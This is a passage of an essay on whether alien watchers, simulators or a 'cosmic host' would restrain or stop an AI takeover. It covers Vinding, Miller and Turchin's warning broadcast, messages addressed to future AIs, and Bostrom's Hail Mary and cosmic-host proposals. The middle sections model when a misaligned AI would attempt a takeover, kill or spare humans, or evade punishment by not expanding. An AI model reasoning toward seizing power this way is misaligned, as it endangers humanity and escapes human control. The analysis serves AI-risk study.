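The objection rules out watchers who act whenever a great many humans are about to die. It is much weaker against Miller's claim, because none of those catastrophes threatened anyone beyond Earth, while an AI that could consume the galaxy would. But the objection also makes his claim much less comforting, since any watchers it doesn't rule out would act for their own sake.

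Some watchers might tolerate any disaster short of human extinction. History is consistent with that but only weakly supports it, because people can look back only on a history in which humanity survived, whether or not anyone was guarding it. Watchers who had been here for a hundred million years, as Hanson's story allows, would also have let an asteroid wipe out the dinosaurs.

Watchers who came to study Earth are the most likely to protect humanity. Vinding argues that they would plausibly be willing to intervene occasionally to prevent human self-destruction, because they would learn more about future expanding civilizations from one that survived than from one that collapsed. The argument is good when applied to nuclear war, which would end the history they were studying.

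An AI takeover would replace one civilization with another, so watchers who study civilizations would still have one to observe. The successor might be the kind of expanding civilization they expect to meet one day. They could learn how such a machine arises and what it does with a planet, then stop it at the edge of the Solar System. These watchers could therefore have a strong reason to prevent a nuclear war but hardly any to prevent a takeover. They might still preserve some humans, as in Vinding's scenario of aliens keeping Earth as a "living library", but those humans would no longer run their own affairs.

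Long cites a harsher argument from Deardorff, an earlier writer on the subject, who held that aggressive societies tend to destroy themselves, so aliens would be sensible to leave young ones alone until they outgrow that phase. A society that destroyed itself would only have proved unfit to join the others. Under this policy, the watchers would have good reason not to interrupt an AI disaster, because it would be a test.

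### Accidents that would reach the watchers too

Some physicists have considered the possibility that empty space is not in its lowest energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough event could tip a small region into a lower state, and this change, called vacuum decay, would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Vinding argues that if extremely powerful watchers exist, people should be much more confident that no group of humans can cause vacuum decay, because watchers who have not caused it themselves would be unlikely to let anybody else run a real risk of it.

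The argument that watchers would intervene is stronger for vacuum decay than for AI. They could let an AI take Earth and still contain it, but they could not contain vacuum decay once it had begun, so they would have to act beforehand. Their values would matter little, because almost any goal requires that they continue to exist.

Still, the claim covers only real risks. If the watchers knew that no experiment could trigger vacuum decay, they would do nothing, and the laws of physics would protect us whether or not anyone was watching. Present experiments are usually thought safe because cosmic rays already produce more energetic collisions than any human accelerator. The absence of vacuum decay here so far is weak evidence of safety, since nobody would survive to remember it and the destruction would arrive almost at the same time as the first light from it.

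A superintelligence that learned to trigger vacuum decay could threaten to do so and demand whatever it liked from stronger neighbours. Watchers who thought this possible would want to stop any independent superintelligence from learning how, even one that treated humans well. With everything at stake, they would have little reason to choose a slow, careful method over a quick one.

### Missiles in Montana

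Vinding suggests checking his claim about self-destruction against the many reports by missile officers that UFOs interfered with nuclear weapons. If those reports were true, they would describe the only known cases of watchers intervening.

The best-known report comes from Robert Salas, who in 1967 controlled ten nuclear missiles from an underground bunker near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. He told investigators that guards called to report a glowing reddish-orange oval above the front gate, and that all ten missiles then went out of action, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Pentagon Disinformation That Fueled America’s UFO Mythology* (2025). He believes that aliens were trying to stop a nuclear war. Salas is one of five former Air Force members whom AARO, the Pentagon's UFO office, interviewed about events between 1966 and 1977. Some described sightings near missile silos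 and others described launch facilities that went offline, according to The Electric's *Pentagon report finds no evidence of extraterrestrial activity* (2024). AARO's *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* (2024), the first volume of its history, covers these stories and found no evidence of extraterrestrial activity.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that AARO's investigators thought they had found a human cause. A nuclear explosion gives off a burst of electromagnetic energy that can ruin electronics, and the Air Force wanted to know whether its missiles would survive such a burst. So it built a generator that stood on a portable platform 60 feet above the ground, sometimes glowed bright orange, and sent pulses down the cables into the bunker. The Air Force never told the crews about the test because the Soviet Union might have heard about it too.

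Tim Gallaudet, Christopher Mellon and Marik von Rennenkampff, three former officials who advocate disclosure, dispute this account in The Hill's *Did the Pentagon spread false UFO stories?*. They point out that, according to the documents behind it, the proposal to design and build the generator dates from 1971, four years after the event. They also doubt that anyone could have put up such a machine, with ten concrete braces weighing 3,250 pounds each, outside a guarded gate without the guards noticing.

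Timothy Phillips, AARO's former deputy director, has given a different explanation, that an electrical storm set off a chain of transformer failures. In a letter published by the UFO researcher Hastings (2025) in *UFOs at Missile Base*, von Rennenkampff disputes this by quoting the missile wing's official histories. According to those histories, the ten missiles of Echo Flight, another group at the same base, shut down at 8:45 a.m. on 16 March 1967, six hours before a transformer failed. The Air Force ruled out the weather, and when engineers simulated a transformer failure, they found no significant electrical noise on the lines. They suspected an electromagnetic pulse or static electricity but never traced the source.

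On this evidence both explanations look doubtful, but the advocates' own documents also damage their case. The same histories record that investigators had "disproven" rumours of UFOs around Echo Flight, where the public record does confirm a shutdown. Salas served at Oscar Flight, where witnesses place the shutdown on 24 March. Air Force files contain many UFO reports from the surrounding area that night, but the letter concedes that no public document records the Oscar shutdown, and attributes this to non-disclosure agreements. Only the witnesses connect a UFO to a shutdown, and those whom AARO interviewed began to tell their stories publicly in the 1990s.

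Phillips said that AARO would cover such cases in a further historical report. In 2026, an advocate of disclosure complained in Public's *Department Of War Denies Existence Of Video* that AARO still had not published its second volume, which its director had promised for early 2025.

The files that the Pentagon began releasing in 2026 add more reports. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon UAP Release* describes a 1949 conference at Los Alamos about green fireballs over New Mexico, and a 2015 lockdown at Pantex, the only US plant that assembles nuclear weapons, after ground radar detected a silent, diamond-shaped object. It stresses that the government has not publicly explained any of the cases at nuclear sites. This is unsurprising because the releases consist of unresolved cases. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Releases Second Batch of UAP Files* (2026), the Pentagon also cautions that many of the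 materials "lack a substantiated chain-of-custody". The Debrief's *AARO's latest UAP report finds no evidence of exotic technology* covers cases where AARO had better information. It reports 50 incidents at US nuclear facilities in the latest annual count, all involving recognisable drones, most often quadcopters.

Even if Salas were right, his story would be an odd example of protection. Ten missiles out of about a thousand of their type went offline for a while, and the rest could still have destroyed the Soviet Union. An unexplained loss of missiles could also look like the start of an attack, and Vinding warns that somebody might mistake a UFO for an enemy aircraft and set off a nuclear war. If true, the story would show that watchers can disable guarded machines without hurting anyone, which a rescue from AI would require. Nothing in the record so far gives good reason to believe they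 have done so.

### What silence is evidence of

Vinding calls his prediction falsifiable. Humans are building ever more capable AI and nobody has visibly stopped them, so the prediction may seem to have begun to fail.

Let B be the hypothesis that watchers are here and would stop any technology that could compete with theirs. Take 0.001 as its starting probability, which is Vinding's figure for watchers if nobody has seen anything unusual, and suppose for simplicity that all watchers would behave this way. Let q be the chance that they would have acted by a given point in a way people could see. If nobody has seen them act, then

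P(B | no visible action) = 0.001 × (1 − q) / (0.001 × (1 − q) + 0.999)

Everything depends on q, and the values here are guesses:

| What humans have done without interference | Chance that such watchers would have stopped it | Probability of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Built today's AI systems | 5% | 0.00095 |
| Built a superintelligence that stays on Earth | 50% | 0.0005 |
| Settled another star system with self-replicating probes | 95% | 0.00005 |

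Today's AI runs in data centers on Earth and is no competition for a civilization that can cross interstellar space. Watchers with Vinding's motive have had almost no reason to act yet, so their inaction is almost no evidence that they don't exist. An interstellar settlement would be a real test, and if they didn't intervene, the probability that they exist would fall about twentyfold. A superintelligence would be a partial test, but if it were misaligned, humans might not survive to learn the result.

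The lack of any intervention so far is stronger evidence about where a limit might lie. Long takes the Voyager probes' safe passage as a sign that any physical barrier must lie much further out. Suppose that watchers, if they exist, were equally likely to act at the first nuclear weapon, the first spacecraft to leave the region of the planets, the first superintelligence, or the first interstellar colony. Humans have done the first two, so the chance that watchers exist would have fallen by half. If they do exist, the chance of each remaining limit would have risen from 25 percent to 50 percent. If humans then built a superintelligence and nothing happened, only the colony would be left. The longer nothing happens, the later any limit must come, and a late limit is the least likely to save people from an AI.

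Vinding's remark about motives supports the same conclusion. He argues that if the watchers' overriding goal were to keep Earth from becoming a threat, they would presumably have acted long ago, when it was easy. Their inaction suggests that they care more about something else, or are sure they can stop us at the last moment.

Suppose AI development stalled for no reason anyone could find. If hidden sabotage would cause such a stall half the time when B is true, and unlucky engineering or economics would cause one 5 percent of the time anyway, the stall would raise the probability of B from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. That is still low enough that people would do better to look for an ordinary cause.

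### Counting on rescue

A rescue requires several conditions to hold together, which makes it less likely than any one of them. As a rough illustration, if watchers are here, they might have a 90 percent chance of noticing a takeover in time, an 80 percent chance of objecting, and a 90 percent chance of being strong enough to stop it. They might have only a 30 percent chance of acting before humanity is lost, because expansion is more likely to trigger a response, and a 50 percent chance of sparing humans when they act. Each figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Together they give about a 10 percent chance of rescue, so even someone certain that watchers existed should expect about nine in ten takeovers to end without one.

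If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that watchers exist, the chance of rescue is about one in ten thousand. That would lower a 10 percent risk of an AI takeover to 9.999 percent. A developer who took less care because rescue was possible, and so raised the risk by even a thousandth of a percentage point, would cancel the benefit.

Watchers would also add dangers. Even if humans managed to shut down an escaped AI after it began launching probes, they might not survive if watchers had seen the launches and decided to remove the source. Under one policy in the table, even a well-behaved AI would lead the watchers to destroy its makers.

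Confinement would matter to people who judge AI risk mainly by its effect on the far future. Miller warns that humanity is gambling with every living world in its region, and watchers who kept a misaligned AI inside the Solar System would remove most of that danger. Others could then use the resources the AI never reached, which cut the loss by almost half in the earlier example. But this benefit depends on the watchers existing, and people and animals on Earth would lose as much as before.

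The possibility of watchers slightly strengthens the case for one precaution, Riché's "Plan B", which would make early AI systems averse to colonizing space. The plan was meant to leave resources for distant civilizations, but the same aversion would also make an escaped AI less likely to provoke watchers near Earth. The aversion would be worth having even if there were no watchers.

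## Whether the chance of being watched would restrain an AI

Watchers could restrain an AI without acting, or even existing, if the AI thought they might punish it. But real watchers would not deter an AI that was sure nobody was there. Watchers who respond to expansion would probably act after humans had lost control of Earth, but fear of them would give an AI a reason to hold back earlier, while it was still deciding whether to seize power.

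### Miller's broadcast

James Miller wants humans to create that reason deliberately. In *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, Miller and avturchin (the username of Alexey Turchin) proposed in 2025 that humans use existing radio transmitters, such as those of NASA's Deep Space Network, to warn aliens that Earth may soon produce a misaligned superintelligence. Humans would advise them not to run or build anything described in a signal from Earth until they had checked that no malicious AI controlled the planet.

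The warning is meant to make a takeover less attractive to an AI. An AI that tries to seize Earth risks destruction, and the faster it could spread afterwards, the more risk it would accept. Once warned, distant civilizations would not build copies of it from a radio message, so it would have to send ships. A reply in the discussion gives the example of the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. A ship at 90 percent of the speed of light would arrive about 280,000 years after the warning, giving the inhabitants time to build defences.

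Humans could also add a rule to the message, asking aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well, and promising to do the same for any AI the aliens built. *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* contains a harsher version, in which humans who had solved alignment would refuse to cooperate with any superintelligence that did not share its creators' values.

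The message could work even if no alien received it, because AI developers would probably include it in their training data. Miller and Turchin hope that a future superintelligence would then give more weight to the existence of aliens when deciding what to do with humans.

They also recommend distant targets because the AI would stay uncertain for longer. A message to Andromeda and any reply would take about 5 million years in total, and until then the AI could not treat silence as proof that nobody had heard. Miller and Turchin imagine a "reverse dark forest", where civilizations stay mostly quiet so that dangerous AIs cannot tell who is out there.

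### Earlier attempts to persuade an AI

In 2007, Rolf Nelson publicly promised that if humans ever built a friendly AI, he would have it simulate the hostile AIs that others might have built, and switch off any that destroyed the simulated humanity. A real hostile AI could then never be sure that it was not in one of these simulations.

Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2017) collects this and many other arguments and addresses them to AIs. He wrote mainly for a "Young AI", one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. In the 2021 version, he suggests that an AI should assign at least a 50 percent chance to being in a simulation, a 10 percent chance to the simulation being a test of its behaviour, and a 10 percent chance to the test being about how it treats its creators. Multiplied together, these give a 0.5 percent chance of such a test. He thinks keeping humans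 alive would use less than a millionth of a powerful AI's resources, so even this small chance would make it worthwhile.

Donald Hobson objected that an AI might care only about the real world and so ignore the possibility that it was in a simulation. Turchin replied that real aliens could also be observing it and might refuse to deal with an AI that had betrayed its makers. He adds that if aliens are near Earth, they probably have rules and could punish an AI that broke them by killing humans. He puts the chance that this whole hypothesis is true below 1 percent.

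Hobson's objection doesn't apply to watchers, because they would be in the same world as the AI. The weak step is guessing which rules they would enforce, because most of the motives discussed earlier would lead them to punish expansion but not murder.

Turchin describes such messages as the last line of defence, useful only if every other safeguard has failed, and estimates that publishing his own improves humanity's chance of survival by around 1 percent. A more recent message, *Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025), updates an earlier letter by Miller, Olle Häggström and others that asks advanced AIs to be kind to life on Earth.

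### Bostrom's "Hail Mary"

These messages are all meant to change what an AI believes, but Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, proposes changing what it wants. He fears that programmers may not learn in time how to give an AI human values, so he looks for a simpler goal that might still lead to a good outcome. He names this approach after the Hail Mary, a long, desperate pass at the end of an American football game.

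In one version, programmers would build the AI to work out what alien superintelligences would tell it to do if they knew its situation, and then do it. If some of those aliens had values close to ours, the result could be much better than a universe of paperclips.

In another version, the AI would want alien superintelligences to build a "cookie", a cheap object such as a particular one-megabyte data file. It could not build cookies in their territory, but they could do so at almost no cost and receive some influence over the AI in return. The two sides would never communicate. Each would predict what the other was going to do and act on the prediction, an arrangement called acausal trade. Leaving out a very small extra term, Bostrom's formula for the AI's goal is

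U = U1 × (1 + γ × U2)

Here U1 is the AI's main goal, for example the number of galaxies it turns into paperclips. U2 is the share of alien AIs that have built a cookie, and γ sets how much the AI cares about cookies.

Suppose γ is 0.1 and the AI controls 10^11 galaxies. If 1 percent of alien AIs built a cookie, U would rise by a tenth of a percent, so the AI would give up as many as 100 million galaxies to make this happen. Bostrom says a billion, which seems to be a slip. Suppose the aliens capture 1 percent of this gain, 1 percent of them care about humans, and this concern gets 1 percent of the weight in their decisions. Humans would then receive about 100 galaxies, or a thousand using Bostrom's figure.

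This result requires much less kindness than most hopeful stories about AI, but its other conditions are demanding. Programmers would have to install the goal correctly, and aliens would have to guess what the cookie was. They might also copy themselves many times to increase their share of the influence, so Bostrom suggests counting only AIs that arose independently.

The plan does not require watchers near Earth, but they would remove one of its difficulties, because they could inspect the AI's design instead of guessing. They could also use their influence for their own ends and leave humans nothing.

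### How large the chance would have to be

Suppose an AI can gain 5 by cooperating with humans. A takeover would give it 10 but succeeds only with probability 0.6, and failure gives it nothing. Let q be the chance that someone stops the AI after a successful takeover and takes away everything it gained. The AI does better to cooperate if

0.6 × (1 − q) × 10 < 5

This is true only if q is greater than one in six, about 17 percent. The threshold depends heavily on how likely the takeover was to succeed in the first place:

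| Chance that the takeover succeeds | Value of trying if nobody is watching | The AI cooperates if the chance of being stopped afterwards is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50.05% | 5.005 | 0.1% |
| 55% | 5.5 | 9% |
| 60% | 6 | 17% |
| 90% | 9 | 44% |

If an AI thinks there is one chance in a thousand that watchers exist and would stop a takeover, that possibility changes its decision only if the takeover would otherwise have between a 50 and 50.05 percent chance of success. Below that range the AI would cooperate anyway, and above it the AI would still attempt a takeover. Better security would have a much larger effect, because if humans cut the chance of success from 60 percent to 49 percent, the AI would cooperate even if it were certain that nobody was watching.

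The calculation also assumes that watchers would take everything away. If they only confined the AI to the Solar System, it would still have the Sun and the planets. If it valued those at 4, it would cooperate only if the chance of confinement was above 28 percent. If it valued them at 9, even certain confinement would not deter it. An AI that wanted only to protect itself, or to keep some internal score as high as possible, might be content with one star. And an AI that expected watchers to punish only expansion could kill everyone on Earth and avoid punishment by staying in the Solar System.

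Miller and Turchin's warning would lower the prize instead. With a 60 percent chance of success, the prize would have to fall from 10 to below 8.3 before the AI preferred to cooperate. An AI that reached Andromeda 280,000 years late would lose less than 0.03 percent of a billion years of use. Even if it never got Andromeda, it would lose only one of the billions of galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg think probes could reach. The loss would matter more to an AI that cared mostly about the near future, but such an AI would have little use for other galaxies.

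### Sparing humans after a takeover

A small chance of punishment could matter much more to an AI that had already taken over and was deciding whether to keep humans alive. Suppose sparing them took a millionth of its resources, which would be more than 100,000 stars if it controlled the Milky Way, and the punishment for killing them was losing everything. It should then spare them whenever the chance of punishment was above one in a million. If it thought there was one chance in a thousand that watchers existed, and one in a hundred that any watchers would punish it for killing its makers, the combined chance would be one in 100,000, ten times the threshold.

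There might also be watchers who would reward the AI for killing humans, and the two possibilities might cancel out. Turchin answers that killing everyone is irreversible, while an AI that spares humans can still kill them later. This is convincing if the AI is already secure. But a young AI may fear that humans will switch it off or build a rival, so waiting could be risky.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, thinks decision theory gives little reason to expect an AI to spare humanity. He argues that aliens would have to offer the AI more than it could gain by using the Sun and the Earth, and that kind aliens have many other things to spend their resources on. The AI could also scan human brains before killing everyone and sell the scans to any aliens who wanted them. Humans might then live again somewhere, but only because those aliens were generous.

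Soares also argues that a sophisticated AI would ignore threats, because an agent known to give in to threats invites more of them. This is a good objection to Nelson's promise, in which humans would punish an AI purely to influence its choice. The objection is weaker if watchers would stop an expanding machine for their own safety. They would do so whether or not the AI had been warned, so the AI would gain nothing by refusing to give in.

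*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi 2024) disputes Soares's conclusion. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover at only about 25 percent, partly because an AI might care slightly about humans, and partly because aliens it met later might compensate it for keeping humans alive. But even on this less pessimistic estimate, about half of all living people would die.

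### Whether an AI would take the threat seriously

Several readers of the broadcast proposal doubted that anyone could receive the signal. One asked whether a civilization with our technology at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, could detect it, and another asked how large a receiver in Andromeda would need to be. Turchin replied that advanced civilizations would have larger receivers, perhaps as large as a shell around a star, but he gave no calculation. A superintelligence could easily do one. If it found that the signal faded into the background noise, the warning would not reduce its prize or leave it waiting for a reply. Only the text in its training data might still affect it.

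Nearby aliens would not need the signal, since they probably know our situation already, as Miller and Turchin accept. Sending it would also give the AI no evidence that watchers exist, because humans can send a message whether or not anyone is there to receive it. The signal might persuade watchers to adopt the proposed rule about how AIs treat their makers, but the AI would have to guess whether they had.

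An AI would also judge the odds better than humans can. Suppose it began with one chance in a thousand that watchers were here, then searched the Solar System with a 99% chance of finding any that were. If it found nothing, the chance would fall to about one in 100,000. This is far too low to affect a decision about takeover, and when multiplied by the chance that watchers would punish murder, it might also be too low to protect humans. Deterrence would therefore work best on an AI that hadn't had time to search, but such an AI might not be moved by argument at all. One comment on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, an open letter of the same kind, compares the appeal to arguing with a steel rolling machine that has already caught your arm.

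Fear of aliens could make an AI more dangerous. One reader of the broadcast proposal thought the signal might make an AI hurry, because if Andromeda had been warned, every year of waiting would give its opponents another year to prepare. The AI might also think that cooperating with slow, cautious humans would let rivals take territory first. If that lowered the value of cooperation from 5 to 4, the chance of being stopped would have to exceed one in three, rather than one in six, to deter a takeover. An AI that suspected watchers nearby might launch many small probes at once, hoping that some would escape.

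Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* goes further and suggests designing the first advanced AI so that it does not think about aliens. An AI that imagined alien minds in great detail might create conscious beings inside its own computations and harm them. Turchin recognises a related danger in his own approach, which is that an AI might come to serve the imagined wishes of whoever it thinks is testing it instead of its makers' wishes. Developers who followed Arbital's advice would give up any protection that a fear of watchers might provide, but that protection is very small for an AI still deciding whether to seize power.

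## Bostrom's argument for deferring to a cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that immensely powerful beings probably exist somewhere, that they may share rules of conduct, and that humans have moral as well as selfish reasons to build an AI that respects these beings and follows those rules. Miller and Turchin instead want a future AI to worry about what aliens might do to it.

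Bostrom defines the cosmic host as the entity or entities "whose preferences and concordats dominate at the largest scale". A concordat is an agreement, and the largest scale covers everything that exists, including any other universes. The host's members might be galactic civilizations, the operators of a simulation, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom calls the rules of conduct that the host supports cosmic norms.

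None of these beings has to be near Earth. Bostrom thinks it is very far from certain, and "arguably not even likely", that the observable universe contains any other civilization. Proof that nobody was watching Earth would weaken his argument very little.

The paper is a short outline of numbered claims, labelled version 0.5. Mindplex's *Nick Bostrom on superintelligent AI and the cosmic host* (2024) says it looks like a synopsis for a longer paper or a book. In August 2026, Bostrom's website listed no version later than the 2024 draft.

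### Ways for a host to exist

One possibility is that our world is a simulation, which would mean that someone is running it. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: humans will very probably die out before they can run detailed simulations of their own history, civilizations that can run such simulations almost never do, or we are almost certainly living in one. Anyone who doubts the first two has to give the third some probability.

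The universe may also be big enough to contain a host far beyond what we can see. If space has no overall curvature, looks much the same everywhere and does not loop back on itself, it is infinite and contains infinitely many civilizations, some of them extremely advanced. A large enough finite universe would probably contain many too. Some versions of cosmic inflation, the rapid expansion of the early universe, also predict a vast number of other universes, and string theory seems to allow for them.

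A powerful god would also count as a cosmic host. Cannon (2024), in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, calls the host God and considers it incoherent to trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. This criticism is fair if the universe is huge and minds older than ours are common, but someone could consistently believe that human minds are among the first. Humans might also build superintelligences that become a host. In that case, nearly all of human history may be taking place in the presence of a host that humans will create later.

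The chance that we are simulated can depend on whether the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics is true. Under this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Bostrom imagines a quantum coin toss that decides whether a simulator ever arises. Suppose that, if it does, it runs 998 copies of human history alongside the original. If only one outcome happens, the chance that we are simulated is about 50 percent, at least for people who reject the self-indication assumption. Under many-worlds, both outcomes happen, each in a branch with half the weight. Each branch contains one original history, so the originals have a total weight of 1 and the copies 499, and the chance that we are simulated is 99.8 percent. The expected number of copies is 499 in either case, so someone who values all lives impartially may have no reason to act differently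 if many-worlds is true.

Having several routes makes a host more probable than any one of them does. If each of the five routes had a 30 percent chance and they were independent, which they are not quite, at least one would hold 83 percent of the time. But they lead to very different hosts:

| How the host exists | What it could do to Earth directly | What could give it common rules |
|---|---|---|
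| Somebody simulates our world | Anything, unless the simulation's purpose rules it out | The wishes of one operator, or agreement among several |
| Civilizations live beyond our reach, in this universe or others | Nothing | Similar development, or predicting one another |
| A god or gods exist | Anything | In some theologies, the unity of a single being |
| Humans build superintelligences that become a host | Nothing yet, and perhaps everything later | Their makers' choices, and what they learn about others |

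Someone who believes in a cosmic host only because the universe is probably infinite can only infer beings that can never affect Earth. They cannot assume that the host has a simulator's power when they ask whether defying it would be dangerous, or that it is unified like God when they ask whether its members agree on anything.

### Influence over places it does not control

Some regions may lie beyond the reach of every member of the cosmic host, and members may choose not to control others. A simulator might have to leave its simulation alone because interference would spoil the simulation's purpose. In some theologies, God leaves people room for free will. Bostrom compares this to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. Even if they could legally inject the child with a serum that guaranteed it, they might refuse out of respect for the child's autonomy and still hope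 the child chose the farm.

Host members may care about such places out of concern for whoever lives there. They may also care because of how other members respond to humans. For example, member A may want humans to act in a certain way because member B predicts what humans will do and adjusts its own conduct based on that prediction.

The host could also influence an AI from a distance through acausal trade, which Bostrom's cookie plan relied on. Suppose an AI built on Earth wants less suffering everywhere. A civilization it can never reach might treat the weak beings in its own territory well only if it predicts that AIs like this one will do the same in theirs. An AI that understood this would have a reason to treat humans well.

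Bostrom (2022) makes a related point with an office analogy in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, an earlier draft in which he introduced the host. Only the junior manager can punish or promote the worker, but the senior manager can punish or promote the junior manager. A sensible worker therefore pays attention to what the senior manager wants. The analogy works only if the junior manager knows that the senior manager exists, and no government or company on Earth currently adjusts its conduct to a cosmic host.

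One difficulty is that two civilizations might reason so differently, or hold such different theories of rational choice, that neither one's decision reveals anything about the other's. One reply is that they do not need to simulate each other in detail. According to *Acausal normalcy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, two parties can do better by writing arguments or formal proofs about each other, which avoids the endless loop of A simulating B simulating A. But proving something about an alien still requires some idea of how it reasons.

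In a large enough universe, some civilizations would presumably reason as humans or their AI do, and these civilizations could predict one another. But the beings able to influence Earth in this way would then be the ones most like us, and their rules might be close to our own. The argument would still hold, but the host would be a narrower group.

Other civilizations may not want to influence anyone. The novelist Stanisław Lem suggested in 1964 that advanced civilizations might reach limits such as information overload and withdraw until they merge with their surroundings. Under John Smart's transcension hypothesis, they all retreat into ever smaller and denser environments resembling black holes. They would send no messages, because a message would make the young civilizations receiving it more alike. The aestivating civilizations described earlier would be dormant most of the time.

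Bostrom's argument can still work if many civilizations are indifferent, since it requires only that some care, and a vast universe could contain many that do even if they were a small minority. The prudential side is hardly affected, because indifferent civilizations would neither reward nor punish anyone. The moral side is weakened more, since it is hard to say why the wishes of an interested minority should bind everyone else. Smart's civilizations damage the argument less than they seem to. If nearly all civilizations refrained from shaping younger ones, leaving the young alone would itself be a cosmic norm, and an AI from Earth could follow it.

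### How they might come to share norms

Bostrom allows for anything from members who fight or ignore one another to a fully unified host. He describes two ways separate members could come to share norms.

The first is convergence. Sufficiently wise beings might arrive at the same preferences. Societies with AI advisers and the technology to redesign themselves might be drawn towards the same values or institutions. Human societies have not converged very far, but Bostrom does not count this as strong evidence against convergence, because humans have not yet had such technology. Nearly all civilizations that fail to align their AI might even fail in the same direction and so produce machines with the same goal.

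The second is coordination. Members who meet could develop norms as people do, and those who never meet could each choose the conduct they expect the others to choose. Bostrom adds that a civilization might simply dislike the disapproval of others, who can condemn a type of act without learning of a particular case. Even enemies may want a common rule, as when two countries at war both wish that a strong enough arbitrator would step in and stop them.

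The evidence for convergence is thin. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that evolution does not tend to produce human-like intelligence, and points out that dolphins and octopuses are clever but have not come close to building a radio telescope. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow modelled agents with randomly chosen desires and found only mild shared tendencies, such as keeping future choices open and avoiding changes to their own desires. If agents picked at random share so few methods, there is little reason to expect them to share ultimate aims.

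Members of the host would not be a random sample, however, if Knutsson is right that species able to settle space must have learned to cooperate. Cooperation also requires much less than full agreement. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future*, each person can spend money on something only they want or on something everybody values. Spending privately gives each person a utility of 1, while an agreement to fund the shared good gives each person 1,000. Those figures would fit a million people who each value a unit of the shared good a thousandth as much as a unit of their private one, so nobody would buy it alone. A small overlap in values could be enough for a deal, but with no overlap there would be no shared good to fund.

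Norms that arise from contact are also hard to enforce. Civilizations thousands of light years apart could check what happened at their common border, but hardly what happened deep inside each other's territory. Their agreements would probably cover expansion in much more detail than how a civilization treats its own weaker members. Rules about that treatment would depend on mutual prediction, which is a more doubtful mechanism than contact.

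### Why humans should comply

Humans would have prudential reasons to respect cosmic norms if the host could affect humans or anything they cared about. Bostrom also gives three kinds of moral reason, which depend on different views of what morality is.

On the constitutive view, cosmic norms, or an idealized version of them, are part of what morality is. This view comes from *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, where Bostrom says a society's moral norms are the rules that would describe its members' praise and blame if their reactions were slightly idealized. If people condemn an act only because they have a fact wrong, their condemnation does not reveal a real norm. Communities exist within larger ones, as families and professions do within humanity, and each level can have its own norms. The host's norms would be at the top, and Bostrom calls them higher morality. He expects them to be more idealized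 than ours because the host has superintelligence to work out what its members would think on long reflection. The members may also live closer to their ideals than humans do.

Bostrom himself raises the objection that this turns the wishes of the powerful into moral truth, since powerful actors have more say in forming norms. He answers that norms protecting the weak may have arisen anyway, that strong members who care about the weak could use their influence to help them, and that higher morality may require some care for those who are worse off. He offers no evidence for any of these possibilities, and if the strong merely imposed the rules, the result would look more like domination than morality.

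Under the derivative reasons, morality is something other than the host's norms, but it still tells us to defer or cooperate. For example, if the other passengers in a train's sleeping compartment want the window open, a passenger may have a duty to leave it open even if he is strong enough to force it shut. A guest should follow the house rules, even odd ones. A new immigrant may have to obey mildly harmful laws she had no part in making, even if nobody would catch her breaking them.

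Humans did not choose to enter the cosmos, as the guest and the immigrant chose to come. Nor does anything they do today reach a civilization beyond the observable universe, the way the draught reaches the other passengers. The comparisons fit better once a civilization starts to expand. An AI that sent probes to other galaxies might be entering space it shares with others, so these reasons apply more to what humans may build than to how they live now.

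The epistemic reasons apply only if there are moral truths independent of what anyone agrees on. Members of the host would surpass humans in almost every other field of knowledge, so Bostrom asks why our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, should be better than the average member at finding moral truths. The argument has merit, but knowledge of morality might depend partly on sympathy or the capacity to suffer, and an alien machine could excel at physics without having either.

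### Norms that nobody can discover

A civilization that wants to follow the cosmic host's rules must first know what they are. The host has sent no message, and Bostrom grants that one might think we can learn its opinions only through our own thinking. If so, deferring to the host would amount to deferring to ourselves.

Bostrom replies that the exercise can still improve our thinking, just as it helps in a quarrel to ask how an outsider would see it. People could ask what moral views observers with a different evolutionary origin would reach. They could also keep resources in reserve, intending to use them for moral ends once they hear from the host or come close to matching its knowledge.

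Bostrom also points out a flaw in waiting. Humans who don't know how strong they are compared with others in the cosmos have selfish reasons to be considerate, since they may turn out to be weak. Their better-informed descendants might discover that they are strong and lose those reasons, much as people would stop buying fire insurance if they learned their house would never burn. If later humans can't be trusted to follow the norms, the host may care a good deal about what humans decide now.

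Bostrom guesses that, under the host's norms, humans should avoid harming or disrespecting things here that the host is likely to care about, support cooperation that benefits all sides, contribute resources for those norms to govern, and be modest and willing to learn. He thinks the norms may have a short version that anyone can understand, such as "Loving kindness".

The AI researcher Andrew Critch offers a more systematic method in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026). He starts with two people who have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow but cannot communicate to settle the time or place. If each knows that the other is also guessing, they will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Adding ten strangers makes that answer safer, because a large group's most common answer is easier to predict than one person's choice. As people grow more confident, they become more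 willing to take part, which makes everyone more confident still.

Critch then replaces the meeting place with a moral question and the tourists with all plausible intelligent civilizations. Each participant is asked separately whether lying is good or bad and tries to give the answer most others will give, and all of them know that this is the aim. They share no history, but they know that every participant comes from a successful civilization, so they can ask whether a norm or its opposite does more to help civilizations survive and grow at ever larger scales. Critch thinks some questions, including the one about lying, have a fairly natural answer under these conditions.

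Bostrom distinguishes the claim that civilizations would converge on calling something good from the claim that it is good. The verdicts are also only partial, so "lying is bad" means that lying counts against a plan, but the plan may still be worth carrying out.

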